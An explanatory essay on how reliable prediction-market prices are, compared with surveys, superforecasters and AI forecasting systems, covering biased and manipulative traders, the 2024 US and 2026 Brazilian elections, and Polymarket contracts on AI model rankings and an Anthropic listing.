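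In laboratory experiments, Healy (2010), in *Prediction markets*, found that an iterated poll did better than an exchange when there were few traders and the information was complex. In an iterated poll, people answer, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* proves that markets always beat polls within its model, but the polls in that model question everyone just once, at the same time. The market wins because its traders can react to one another over several rounds, which forecasters can also do in teams and iterated polls.

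### Superforecasters, analysts and real money

According to *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities and Yagudin, 2022), the Good Judgment Project's best algorithm beat the intelligence agencies' internal prediction market by about 30% in the tournament. The algorithm drew on thousands of ordinary forecasters as well as superforecasters, but the result is often reported, including by Penn Today, as superforecasters beating intelligence analysts with access to secrets. The project's own market did about as well as the agencies' market, so much of the 30% seems to come from the algorithm, which the researchers had picked out of several after seeing the results.

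Technicalities and Yagudin found surprisingly few studies that compare skilled forecasters with experts in the subject. Only one, which was unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters had an advantage of about 3%. This gives little reason to prefer a generalist with a good record to a panel of specialists, provided the specialists give probabilities and somebody combines them properly.

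Superforecasters have done well against real-money prices on interest rates. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, compared its panel with Polymarket on whether four central banks would raise, hold or cut rates at 25 meetings. Karvetski reports in *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* that the panel's average Brier score was 0.102, against 0.126 for Polymarket, and that the panel was closer on 76% of days. He also cites the Financial Times's finding that superforecasters continued to beat the market during 2025.

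Good Judgment sells these forecasts. Its 1,756 daily comparisons cover only 25 decisions, and central banks react to the same shocks, so a panel that correctly judged the path of inflation once could gain an advantage at several meetings. The company's comparison on the 2026 Senate races also favoured its forecasters, but that result depended on Alaska. These results make a reasonable case for the panel on interest rates but a weak one on elections.

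### Asking the traders instead

If a market works by collecting what its traders know, an organiser could skip the trading and ask them. Researchers have tried both methods to predict whether published studies would replicate, meaning that a new team would repeat the study and find the same effect. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four such projects, with 103 findings from psychology, economics and other social sciences. Researchers first estimated in a survey the probability that each finding would replicate, then traded contracts that paid out if it did. The paper counted only the survey answers of people who also traded.

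| Findings | Number | Replicated | Market correct | Survey correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychology, three journals | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Psychology, many laboratories | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% |
| Social science in *Science* and *Nature* | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% |
| All | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% |

The market's seven-point lead in correct calls could be chance. Its mean absolute error was lower than the survey's, 0.384 against 0.423, and the difference is statistically significant. But that measure favours forecasts far from 50%, and market prices were further from 50% than the survey averages. The averages, spreads and correlations that Gordon and colleagues report imply a Brier score of about 0.190 for the market and 0.204 for the survey.

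Most of that gap disappears when each source is adjusted with the straight line that best fits the results, which changes the scores to 0.166 and 0.170. Both sources had overestimated the share of findings that would replicate, putting it at just over 60%. Trading therefore added very little information about which findings were sound, and mainly made the forecasts more extreme, as the sharpening step does in a prediction poll. In a later project, *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, prices and survey answers had a correlation of 0.90, so they were nearly the same forecast.

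A rule that needs no experts predicted replication about as well as the market. Findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less, which indicates fairly strong statistical evidence, replicated 74% of the time, compared with 28% of the others. Someone who expected only the first group to replicate would have been right about 73% of the time, the same as the market. Market prices, which can express degrees of doubt, still correlated more strongly with the outcomes, at 0.58 compared with 0.46 for the rule. But traders could read the original papers, so their prices probably partly reflected the p-values.

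Neither markets nor surveys are reliable on every kind of study. Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, cite a project in which both methods got only half of 22 results right. The project's experiments tested established theories in new settings, so traders couldn't simply judge the quality of an earlier study.

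Sports betting gives similar results, with far more events and real money. *Prediction Without Markets* found that the Las Vegas market was only 1% more accurate at predicting football scores than a poll of enthusiasts, and 3% more accurate than a three-parameter statistical model. The fans had probably seen the betting lines, as Dana and colleagues point out, so their answers may partly reflect the market's predictions.

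A survey is cheaper to run than a market, but about 65% of the eventual reduction in the replication markets' error came in the first hour of trading. Trades near the end mostly added noise. An organisation that has already gathered the right people should get most of a market's benefit by asking each of them for a probability, especially if it can weight the answers by past accuracy.

### AI forecasters

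AI systems can now match skilled human forecasters in tournaments. Metaculus regularly compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 11 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Points are based on the log score, and a 20-point lead means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome 1.2 times the probability the bots did. On questions from May to August 2026, the lead shrank to 0.26 points, a statistical tie (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

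The Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, shows the same progress. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that humans took the first two places in an earlier contest in 2026 and an AI system from the start-up Preseen came third. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in September, the first time one had won. A cup has only about 50 questions, so luck plays a large part in who comes first. Not every AI system is this good. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that a bot Metaculus had built around a general-purpose model came 33rd in the spring cup.

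These contests don't show whether AI beats a market. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests this more directly because half of its questions come from forecasting platforms and forecasters see the current price or crowd forecast. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that a system from Cassi AI had overtaken the superforecasters on these questions, though the difference was well within the margin of error. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters had answered only once, in 2024, while the AI systems kept improving.

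*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with the market price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because a few of 527 forecasters will look good by luck. The two that came closest were Cassi's system, with a Brier score 0.022 better than the market's, and the superforecasters, who scored 0.083 against the market's 0.100 on 57 questions. Both had featured in the public debate beforehand, so Dominus reasonably tested them without the correction, and both then did significantly better than the market.

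ForecastBench showed forecasters a price that was ten days old by the time their answers were due, but the analysis scores them against the price on the due date, which makes the test slightly harder. The newer price was better by about 0.008, so some of the 442 may have improved on the price they saw. The "market" is also a mixture of real-money prices from Polymarket, play-money prices from Manifold and untraded forecasts from Metaculus, so beating it doesn't establish that an AI system can beat a busy real-money exchange.

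Many AI forecasts depend heavily on the market price. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models with and without it, and scores them on an index where 100 is perfect and a constant forecast of 50% gets 50. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but copying the price would have scored 70.9. Better systems improve on the price. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes one that scored 0.075 (lower is better) on a set of ForecastBench questions with access to the price, compared with 0.096 for the price alone.

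Gains of about 0.02 are close to the most a forecaster can hope for. *Foresight Arena* (2026) estimates that even a good AI system can beat a busy, well-calibrated market by only 0.01 to 0.03, because little avoidable error remains. In the Financial Times's test on Federal Reserve decisions, AI only matched the market, according to Dominus.

An AI model without internet access has no information about events after its training ended, so *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares each model with the last market price before that date. If nobody had placed a bet by then, it uses the market's opening value, which is 50% by default, so beating it doesn't show that a model forecasts better than bettors.

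### Weighing a panel against a price

A panel deserves more weight than a market price when its members give probabilities, its past forecasts on similar questions have been scored, and the market is small or the event is many months away. A commentator who gives no probability deserves no weight as a forecaster, but may report a fact that traders have missed.

Suppose a contract on a government falling within a year costs 20 cents, after only $3,000 of trading. A panel with a good record puts the chance at 10%. If its members hadn't looked at the price, a sensible forecast would be about 13%, which gives the panel twice the market's weight. If they had looked, their 10% already reflects the price, and averaging would count the market twice. The sensible forecast is then 10%, provided the panel's past adjustments have made prices more accurate.

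The same applies to an AI system whose forecast is within a point of the price, since it may be copying the price. Neither a panel nor an AI system has shown a large enough advantage to replace the price in a heavily traded election market a week before the vote. Averaging the price with an independent panel forecast is still worthwhile, since the combination beat the price alone in the Good Judgment Project.

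## Checking who sets the price

A price backed by heavy trading usually deserves more trust than one backed by a few hundred dollars, because more money should bring in better-informed traders, though it doesn't always. People who bet on elections are often partisan and seldom resemble the electorate. The price can still be accurate if the traders who influence it most are less biased than the rest, which a reader can partly check.

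### How biased traders can produce a good price

Suppose Adams has a true chance of 66% in the invented race for governor. Her supporters put it at 86% and Baker's supporters put it at 46%. If traders are cautious in the way Gjerstad, Wolfers and Zitzewitz assumed, the price is the average of their beliefs, weighted by how much money each trader has. When the two camps have equal money, their biases cancel and the price is 66 cents. When Adams's supporters have three-quarters of the money, the price is 76 cents.

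That 10-point error is the product of two gaps. Adams's supporters have 25 points more of the money than an even split would give them, and the two camps' beliefs are 40 points apart (0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10). *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* derives a rule of this kind. If either gap is zero, so is the error, which means a market full of Adams supporters can still be accurate if their loyalty doesn't affect their estimates.

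Now suppose the partisans have $8,000 between them, and a group with no favourite brings $24,000 and an estimate of 66%. The price falls from 76 cents to 68.5. The newcomers remove three-quarters of the error because they have three-quarters of the money. If they also offered to buy any number of contracts at 65 cents and sell any number at 67, they would remove nearly all of it. Economists call people who trade at the current price in this way marginal traders.

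### The evidence from Iowa and Kalshi

*Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market* (Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues, 1992) used this idea to explain the first Iowa market, on the 1988 race between George H. W. Bush and Michael Dukakis. Its prices missed Bush's winning margin by less than a percentage point, although its traders were biased. After the third debate, 80% of Dukakis's supporters thought Dukakis had done better, compared with 22% of Bush's. Their trades were biased too. On an average day, 62% of the Bush supporters who traded bought more Bush contracts than they sold, compared with 31% of the Dukakis supporters.

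Forsythe and colleagues identified the marginal traders by their competitive offers in the last three weeks. A trader qualified if, on at least three days, they had an offer that was within two cents of the day's last price or that another trader accepted. Only 22 of the 192 traders qualified. They had invested $56 on average, compared with $21 for the others, and their median return was 9.6%, compared with zero. Their trading showed no statistically significant bias toward the candidate they preferred.

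This is weaker evidence than it seems. Among the marginal traders, Dukakis's supporters bought a net 2.5 more Dukakis contracts a day than Bush's supporters did, and among everyone else the gap was 3.0. Only the second gap is statistically significant, mainly because there were just 22 marginal traders, which makes the estimate for them much noisier. Bush contracts fit the theory better, with a gap of 0.6 among the marginal traders and 2.7 among everyone else.

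Some of the results also follow from the definition. Marginal traders tended to sell when the price rose and buy when it fell, except on days with important news, and Forsythe and colleagues took this as a sign that the traders could recognise news. But a standing offer to sell gets filled when other people are buying, which is when the price tends to rise. People who post offers can also earn part of the gap between bid and ask, so their higher returns may partly reflect patience rather than political judgement.

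Forsythe and colleagues rejected the simpler explanation that opposite biases cancelled out, because the traders didn't favour Bush as strongly as the electorate did. But cancelling requires only equal and opposite errors and an even split of the money, and by election day Bush's supporters held 49.7% of it. In a follow-up, Forsythe et al. (1999) concede that there was "no direct test" of the marginal-trader account.

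Better evidence came from traders' mistakes. *Suckers Are Born but Markets Are Made*, by Kent Oliven and Thomas Rietz, examines trades that were bad whatever the trader believed, such as paying more for a contract than it would have cost to buy a bundle and sell the rest. According to Berg and colleagues' summary, typical Iowa traders often made such mistakes, but those who posted the best bids and offers made them much less often.

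In 2026 Harry Crane and Koleman Strumpf tested the idea in a large market, using anonymous records that Kalshi supplied for *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*. The records cover $338 million of purchases in the last month of the 2024 campaign. Of the traders, 86% were male and half were under 30. Most of the money came from strongly Democratic areas, but 60% of it went on Republican positions.

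People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. Those with more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79% of all the money and put 64% of theirs on Trump in the main contracts. Casual traders' bets leaned about 7 percentage points toward the party their home area favoured, but there was no such lean among people with more than 100 trades, who supplied 93% of the money.

The most active traders also had the highest returns, but they had mostly backed the winner of a single election. The lack of a link between their bets and the politics of their home areas is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on who won. A postcode is a crude guide to a person's politics, but it was good enough to reveal the bias of casual traders. In addition, four-fifths of the money from traders with more than 100 trades came from people who held both sides of a contract at different times. Many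 of them were probably trying to profit from price movements, which gave them little reason to favour either party.

Unbiased traders can offset the biased ones only if the rules let them bet enough. PredictIt limited each trader to $850 per contract. In its 2016 presidential market, registered Republicans put 58% of their contracts on Trump, while registered Democrats put 36% on him. This partisan pattern was much clearer than the one on Kalshi.

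On Polymarket, influence seems to be similarly concentrated. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) cites one study which found that a small minority of skilled accounts drives the accuracy of prices, and another which found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. (The second figure alone wouldn't establish skill, since a few enormous lucky bets could produce it.)

All this supports the view that partisanship needn't distort a large market much. But a trader without partisan bias can still be wrong, for example by trusting the polls too much or too little. If the most active traders all make the same mistake, the other traders won't have enough money to correct the price.

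### Does more trading make prices more accurate?

*What Makes Markets Predict Well?* (Berg, Forsythe and Rietz, 1997) compared 16 Iowa markets to find out what distinguished the accurate ones. Most of the variation in accuracy was associated with the number of different contracts, the volume of trading before the election, and the difference between the standing bids and offers on election eve. Markets with fewer contracts and more trading shortly before the election had smaller errors. In their 2003 review, Berg and colleagues add that presidential markets did better than congressional, state and local ones.

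These influences are hard to separate with only 16 markets. A presidential race attracts more trading than a Senate race, but also more polls and more news, so accuracy that seems to come from volume may come from better public information. A primary with eight candidates is harder to forecast than a two-way race, however many contracts the exchange lists.

The 1996 presidential market is a reason not to rely on volume. Iowa's prices were close to the eventual result for most of the campaign. In the final days, new traders brought in large sums and apparently drove prices the wrong way, and the market closed further from the result than it had been since March.

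On Kalshi in 2024, the heavily traded markets did better against FiveThirtyEight's model than the thinly traded ones, as expected. Nineteen Senate contracts drew about $530,000 each, and their prices were about as accurate as the model. Contracts on 24 House districts drew about $10,000 each over six days. Their Brier score was 0.241, hardly better than the 0.25 earned by giving every candidate 50%, while FiveThirtyEight scored 0.192 and did better in 20 of the 24 districts. Crane and Strumpf acknowledge that they can't tell whether thin trading or a bad week caused the House result. All 24 districts voted on the same day, so one misjudged national swing could explain much of the gap.

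Extra volume probably helps most when a market goes from almost no trading to enough for a well-informed person to earn a worthwhile profit. With $10,000 traded per district, few people would do serious research. Once a market is large enough to reward research, who is betting matters more than the total amount bet.

### Brazil, Wisconsin and Brexit

Brazil's 2026 presidential election showed the limits of a large market. Senator Flávio Bolsonaro led the first round on 4 October with about 47% of the vote. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva was about two points behind, although polls had shown him ahead. *What Prediction Markets Say About Brazil's Runoff* (Petrov, 2026) reported that on 5 October Polymarket gave Bolsonaro about an 85% chance of winning the runoff and Kalshi gave him 82%.

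Polls were much less clear. Gulf Times' *Brazil's right embraces election betting odds amid growing polls scepticism* (2026) reports that polls in mid-October had Bolsonaro about two points ahead, within the margin of error, when his price on Polymarket was 77 cents. The final polls had the two candidates level. The Irish Times' *Lula's shock election victory in Brazil does not prove betting markets failed* (2026) reports that the two exchanges gave Bolsonaro a roughly 80% chance of winning. Lula won on 25 October with 51.79% of the valid vote.

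The formula that turns a lead into a probability gives a two-point lead a 77% chance of winning only if the typical error in the lead is 2.7 points. That would be remarkably small for polls that had just put the wrong candidate first. Traders more likely assumed that the polls were understating the right again. If they added two points to Bolsonaro's lead to make it four, a typical error of 5.4 points would also give 77%. The adjustment was sensible after the first round, but it was in the wrong direction.

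Brazilians might have judged the race more accurately, but Lula's government had banned Polymarket and similar platforms in April. People could get around the ban with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location, but it must have kept many Brazilians out and given foreigners more influence over the price. Foreign traders could read the polls as easily as Brazilians could, but they were less likely to notice Lula gaining among working-class suburban voters, the group that Rybaltowski (2026), in *Lula's upset not indicative of prediction market flaws, experts say*, credits with his win.

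Thin trading between the rounds is another possible explanation. Users had traded about $185 million in contracts on the election by 18 October, but that total covers the whole campaign. It doesn't measure how much new money arrived after the first round, or how much a trader could have bet on Lula without raising his price.

According to EconoTimes' *FhantomBets Said Professional Traders Rated Lula's Runoff Chance at 30% to 40%* (2026), a Polymarket trader known as FhantomBets said that professionals had given Lula a much better chance than the market price implied, and that small bettors had inflated Bolsonaro's odds. If so, the professionals should have bought Lula contracts. A contract worth 35 cents and selling for 20 offers an expected profit of 75%.

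The professionals may not have had enough money to close the gap. If retail traders put Lula's chance at 17% and held five-sixths of the money, and professionals put it at 35% and held the rest, the price would be 20 cents. The marginal-trader account allows for this kind of failure. But FhantomBets's estimate appeared after the result, when it was easy to remember having been doubtful. Records of what large accounts bought before the vote would be much better evidence.

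Lula's win is some evidence that the price was wrong, because it was 2.5 times as likely under a forecast of 50%, based on level polls, as under a price of 20 cents. It isn't proof, since, as defenders of the markets point out, events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. But anyone who counts Trump's 2024 win in the markets' favour should also count Lula's against them, because Trump's win was only 1.2 times as likely under the markets' prices as under the models' forecasts.

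Restricted access can't explain the miss in Wisconsin two months earlier, because American traders could legally bet on that race. Francesca Hong lost the Democratic primary for governor there after trading at around 95 cents. She led the polls, and traders seem to have given that lead too much weight. A 95% chance implies a lead 1.64 times the typical polling error. If primary polls are off by twice as much as the traders assumed, the same lead gives a 79% chance.

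Anyone who had thought so could have paid 5 cents for a contract worth 21, but too few people did. Perhaps the price was right and Hong was the one such favourite in 20 who loses. Otherwise, the active traders shared a mistaken belief about primary polls, and more trading by similar people wouldn't have helped.

In June 2016, Britain voted to leave the European Union by 51.9% to 48.1%. Betting prices that day had implied a roughly 80% to 90% chance of a Remain win, although many polls showed a close race. British people could bet freely, and the market was one of the busiest ever on a political event. Bookmakers later reported that most individual bets had been on Leave but most of the money had been on Remain, so the larger bettors had set the odds.

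Counting bettors instead of money can mislead. On Kalshi in 2024, most people who traded once backed Harris, while the big traders correctly backed Trump. These three upsets are among the most famous of thousands of contests, so they don't measure how often markets fail, but they are a reason not to assume that a busy market contains good local information.

### How long does a manipulated price last?

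A manipulator trades to change the price, whatever he believes about the outcome. In 1916, Democrats claimed that their opponents were sending money to Wall Street to lengthen the odds on Woodrow Wilson and discourage farmers in upstate New York from voting for him. In Brazil, Bolsonaro's supporters shared charts of his rising price on Polymarket. There is no evidence that they manipulated the price, but such charts give a campaign a reason to try.

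In their study of manipulation, Rhode and Strumpf describe a field experiment that one of them ran on the Iowa exchange in 2000. He placed 11 large trades about ten days apart, choosing the candidate by a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones share index so that the trades contained no information. The trades totaled $3,116, about 2% of all the money traded. He traded late in the evening, when few people were watching and a false price had the best chance of lasting.

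On average, the trades raised the price of the chosen contract by about 4% in the first half-hour. Other traders reversed half of that within two hours and all of it within twelve. Trades in only one of the two presidential markets (vote-share and winner-take-all) hardly moved prices in the other. Other traders evidently didn't believe that the trades reflected news about the election.

The experimenter was more convincing when he traded in both markets at once, as someone with real news might. Those price changes lasted about a day. The changes from trades in the second half of the experiment, when the markets were larger, also lasted about a day. With only 11 trades, differences between subgroups could be luck, but they are a reason not to assume that a bigger market always recovers faster.

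The University of Iowa's *New study looks at why it's difficult to manipulate prices* (2013) describes two safeguards that Joyce Berg and Thomas Rietz identified: the $500 limit on each trader and the $1 bundle of contracts. The bundle protects prices only if a manipulator raises one price without lowering the others. If he pushes Adams from 66 cents to 76 and Baker from 34 to 24, the total is still $1 and the bundle offers no profit. To correct the prices, someone then has to bet that Adams is overpriced.

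Rhode and Strumpf also examined two sudden price falls on TradeSports, an online exchange, in 2004. On 15 October, one investor's sales drove the price of George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 in three minutes. Within a few more minutes, the fall was no longer statistically detectable. After a smaller attack in September, the price took about 45 minutes to recover.

The October attack used about $20,000 and attracted coverage in several publications, including the *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000. If the investor wanted publicity, he succeeded even though the price recovered.

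The older Wall Street evidence is less certain, because Rhode and Strumpf had only newspaper allegations. They found 46, of which 19 accused someone of placing real bets to distort the odds. The other 27 concerned bluffs, in which a bettor withdrew his offer when someone accepted it, or wash bets, in which two friends pretended to bet against each other. The fake bets had little effect on the odds.

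Allegations of real betting in favour of a Democratic presidential candidate coincided with a rise of about 12 cents in his price, most of which disappeared within a few days. When Rhode and Strumpf combined presidential, state and city races, Democrats' prices were still above their earlier range after five days, which suggests that distortions lasted longer in local races. The typical allegation of real betting came four days before the election, so a five-day distortion could have lasted until the vote.

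Recent evidence from very small markets is less reassuring. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, randomly assigned 817 markets on Manifold to three groups. They pushed the price up by five percentage points in one group, pushed it down by five in another and left the third alone. Prices moved part of the way back, quickly in the first week and then more slowly, but the effects were still visible after 60 days.

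The markets had an average of 27 traders, and Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any in which a five-point move would have cost more than about $2. They got similar results in a follow-up with a currency that users could exchange for dollars. Prices recovered more fully in markets with more traders and more activity, and in those whose question also appeared on another forecasting site. That last result suggests why TradeSports was different, since everyone could see that nothing had happened to cut Bush's chance from 54% to 10%, whereas a move from 40% to 45% on an obscure question looks plausible.

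Prices also recover less when traders treat the price itself as evidence. Suppose a manipulator has a share w of the money and bets as if the probability were b. The others would estimate it at q on their own, but they give the market price a weight of λ. If the price is the money-weighted average of everyone's beliefs, it settles at

price = (w × b + (1 − w) × (1 − λ) × q) ÷ (1 − (1 − w) × λ)

If a manipulator with 10% of the money bets as if the chance were 90%, while everyone else thinks it is 50% and ignores the price, the price settles at 54 cents. If the other traders give the price half the weight in their estimates, it settles at 57 cents, and if they give it 80% of the weight, it settles at 64 cents. Each trader who follows the price slightly increases the distortion that the next trader sees.

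Following the price is reasonable, because a large trade may come from someone who knows something. If informed traders cause half of all unexplained jumps from 50 to 60 cents and uninformed traders cause the other half, 55 cents is the right price after such a jump until traders find out which kind it was. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) simulates a biased large trader among people who partly follow the price. It notes that much of the evidence for accurate markets comes from exchanges such as Iowa and PredictIt, which limited how much anyone could bet. That record doesn't automatically apply to exchanges where one person can stake millions.

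### The Romney trader and the French trader

David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi studied Intrade's records for the final two weeks of the 2012 presidential race and found that a single trader supplied about a third of the money bet on Mitt Romney and lost almost $4 million. A trader who only wanted to profit from a Romney victory could have bet on him for less on Betfair, where customers were more confident that Obama would win. Paying more on Intrade looks like an attempt to manipulate its widely quoted price.

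Even so, the trader's motive is uncertain. Betfair didn't accept American customers, so an American who sincerely believed Romney would win might have had no better option than Intrade. Because the trader kept buying, the money probably helped to keep Obama's price on Intrade below his price elsewhere until election day, whereas the TradeSports attack had lasted only a few minutes.

In 2024 a French trader bet more than $30 million on Trump through several Polymarket accounts, and many commentators suspected manipulation. He later explained that he had commissioned polls asking people how they expected their neighbours to vote, because he thought some Trump supporters wouldn't admit their own preference. The results convinced him that Trump's support was higher than ordinary polls showed, and he made a very large profit. Sethi, who had suggested manipulation to the *Wall Street Journal*,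 found this explanation persuasive and withdrew the suggestion two weeks after making it.

If his polls were good, his bets made the price more accurate by adding information nobody else had. His profit doesn't prove they were good, since many people who bet on Trump for worse reasons also made money. Trump's price was slightly higher on Polymarket than on Kalshi in the last month, but Crane and Strumpf don't estimate how much of that gap this trader caused.

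An informed bettor normally wants to buy cheaply. He spreads his purchases over time, looks for the lowest price on any exchange he can use, and stops when the price reaches his own estimate. A manipulator wants people to notice the price. He is more likely to buy quickly, stay on the most quoted exchange and buy again each time the price falls back. These signs are useful but not conclusive, because a manipulator can imitate a careful investor and a sincere bettor can be clumsy. (A bettor with secret inside information would also look like an informed one.)

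Manipulators can make a market more accurate in the long run. If someone pushes Adams's price from 66 cents to 76, anyone who knows her true chance is 66% can bet against her at an expected profit of 10 cents. Rhode and Strumpf cite a theoretical model in which these profits pay for other traders' research. This works only if those traders know the new price is wrong and have enough money and time to respond.

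### What to look for on the exchange's page

The order book shows how much it would cost to move the price. Suppose traders are offering 3,000 Adams contracts at 67 cents, 2,000 at 68 and 4,000 at 70. Buying them all would cost $6,170. If Adams's true chance is 66%, the contracts are worth $5,940 on average, so someone who bought them to get a headline would expect to lose only $230 before fees. Other traders may step in as the price rises, so the listed offers understate the market's real depth. But if a few hundred dollars would move the price by five points, the price is barely worth quoting.

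Total volume is a poorer guide, because traders can fake it by buying from themselves. Researchers at Columbia University estimated in 2025 that this wash trading made up about a quarter of Polymarket's volume over roughly three years. Users may have hoped to qualify for future rewards by appearing active. Open interest, the number of contracts that people currently hold, is harder to inflate, because selling a contract to oneself doesn't change it. A trader can still inflate it by holding both sides through different accounts, though that ties up money.

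A wide gap between bid and ask means the price isn't exact, but the forecast may still be good. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) reports that markets with wider spreads had lower forecast errors, and attributes this to specialists trading in niche markets. The errors may also have been lower because many of those markets had easy questions. If the bid is 55 cents and the ask is 75, the market gives a range, and the reader should rely more on a model or panel to choose a number within it.

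Whether residents can legally trade is easy to check and especially important for elections outside the United States. If they can't, the price mostly reflects what outsiders can learn from polls and the news, and it shouldn't outweigh good local polls. Brexit and Wisconsin showed that access alone isn't enough, so it also helps to consider what local traders could know that pollsters don't.

On Polymarket, anyone can look up the largest holders, because a public blockchain records every trade. If one account holds a third of the contracts on one side, it is worth checking when it bought them and whether the price moved at the time. Several large accounts may belong to the same person, as they did in 2024. Kalshi's traders are anonymous to the public, so outsiders have to rely on sudden price changes and comparisons with other exchanges.

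When two exchanges have very different prices for the same event, the first thing to check is whether their contracts have the same rules. If they do, a lasting gap larger than the cost of trading may mean that one large bettor is supporting the price on one exchange, as on Intrade in 2012. Similar prices make that less likely, but they don't count as two independent forecasts. Polymarket and Kalshi were only three points apart on Brazil, and both had the wrong favourite.

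Suppose heavy buying by one account raised the price of Adams's contract from 60 cents to 66 overnight. There has been no news, and another busy exchange still prices her contract at 61 cents. The model gives her a 58% chance. Averaging the model with the 61-cent price puts her chance at about 60%, which is a better estimate than the 62% from using the 66-cent price. If a good new poll in the morning shows Adams further ahead, the buyer may have known about it, and the 66-cent price is worth reconsidering.

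## AI questions that settle within months

Kalshi, Polymarket and the play-money site Manifold now list contracts on AI next to their election markets. Most settle within months, but far less money trades on them than on a national election, and in many cases somebody already knows the answer.

### What trades, and how much

*Prediction Arena* (2026), a test in which AI models trade on real exchanges, selects Kalshi contracts from seven categories, one of which covers AI model rankings and industry events. Other contracts depend on when a model comes out or what it scores on a benchmark. Polymarket's contract on the release of Google's Gemini 3.0 had 3,568 traders in 2025. Another Polymarket contract, with 536 traders, paid only if, by the end of January 2026, Google led a ranking of models and Gemini 3 scored at least 40% on each of two difficult benchmarks.

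In the first half of November 2026, Polymarket's *Anthropic IPO by __?* offered separate contracts on whether Anthropic, developer of the AI model Claude, would list its shares by various dates. Polymarket also listed *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* as a market. The table compares these contracts with two elections, using volumes from 张's *1300亿美元财富一日蒸发，预测市场80%胜率翻车，巴西大选为美国中期选举敲响警钟*.

| Polymarket contract | Volume | Bid and ask for Yes |
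| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.0 release | $6 million | – |
| Google ranking and benchmarks combined | $177,000 | – |
| Anthropic listing, all dates | $6.5 million | – |
| Anthropic listing by 19 November | $15,000 | 22 and 24 cents |
| Anthropic listing by 23 November | $13,000 | 35 and 62 cents |
| Anthropic listing by 31 December | $1.6 million | 66.4 and 69.2 cents |
| Anthropic worth $1.50–1.75 trillion | $68,000 | 62.7 and 68.3 cents |
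| Brazilian president, 2026 | $249 million | – |
| US president, 2024 | $3.7 billion | – |

Trading on all the Anthropic listing dates totalled $6.5 million, and the 2024 presidential contract drew nearly 600 times as much. About half of the $6.5 million was on dates that had already passed, so the total overstates the trading behind each remaining price. The page displayed a 49% chance of a listing by 23 November, which was the midpoint of a 27-cent gap between the buying and selling prices. Nobody seems to have been watching those quotes closely, because a contract for a listing by 23 November cost 62 cents and one for a listing by 25 November cost 61 cents, even though any listing that meets the earlier deadline also meets the later one.

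The price of the combined Google contract doesn't show how likely Gemini was to reach either benchmark score. If the contract's three conditions were independent and had chances of 80%, 70% and 60%, it would be worth about 34 cents, but many other combinations would give the same price.

### A ranking contract from wording to payout

Each month, Polymarket runs a contract on which company has the "best AI model". The contract settles on the scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site calculates each model's score from these votes.

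The contract wording leaves little to judgement. According to Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?*, the October 2025 contract paid out on the company with the highest score at noon Eastern time on 31 October, with ties broken alphabetically by company name. The rules required "style control" to be off. This setting adjusts scores for features such as length and formatting, since voters tend to like long, neatly formatted replies. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* describes a parallel contract with the setting on. Two "best model" contracts could therefore pay out on different companies on the same day, from the same votes.

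By June 2026 the rules also covered website outages. If the leaderboard went offline, Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* would stay open until the site came back, and would be settled from another source if it never did.

In mid-October 2026, traders gave Google a 70% chance of winning that month's contract and Anthropic 23%, as 吳 reported in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (2026). Meta's chance rose from about 1.5% to 3.5% after it launched its Muse Wonder models. OpenAI was below 1%. Because the contract was due to pay on 31 October, these prices mainly reflected which company was already leading and whether a rival could release a better model in time to collect enough votes. A single month's result could provide very little evidence of whether 70% had been the right price.

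吳 took Google's lead as a sign of the market's confidence in its research and development. The contract doesn't measure that. Chatbot Arena's scores use a scale borrowed from chess, on which a model that leads another by d points should win this share of their contests:

share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 10-point lead means winning 51.4% of the votes, but the contract pays the full dollar for a lead of any size. When the best models are this close, luck in the voting can decide the order. A company can improve its odds by entering more models. If it has four and its only serious rival has one, and all five are equally good, it will come first 80% of the time.

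The ranking also leaves out models that the public can't use. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for moving fluids. Scientific American noted that only one other of the seven Millennium Prize Problems had been solved. A month later, traders put OpenAI's chance of leading the October ranking at less than 1%. They may well have been right, because an unreleased model can't win votes from the public, but the price was a poor guide to OpenAI's ability.

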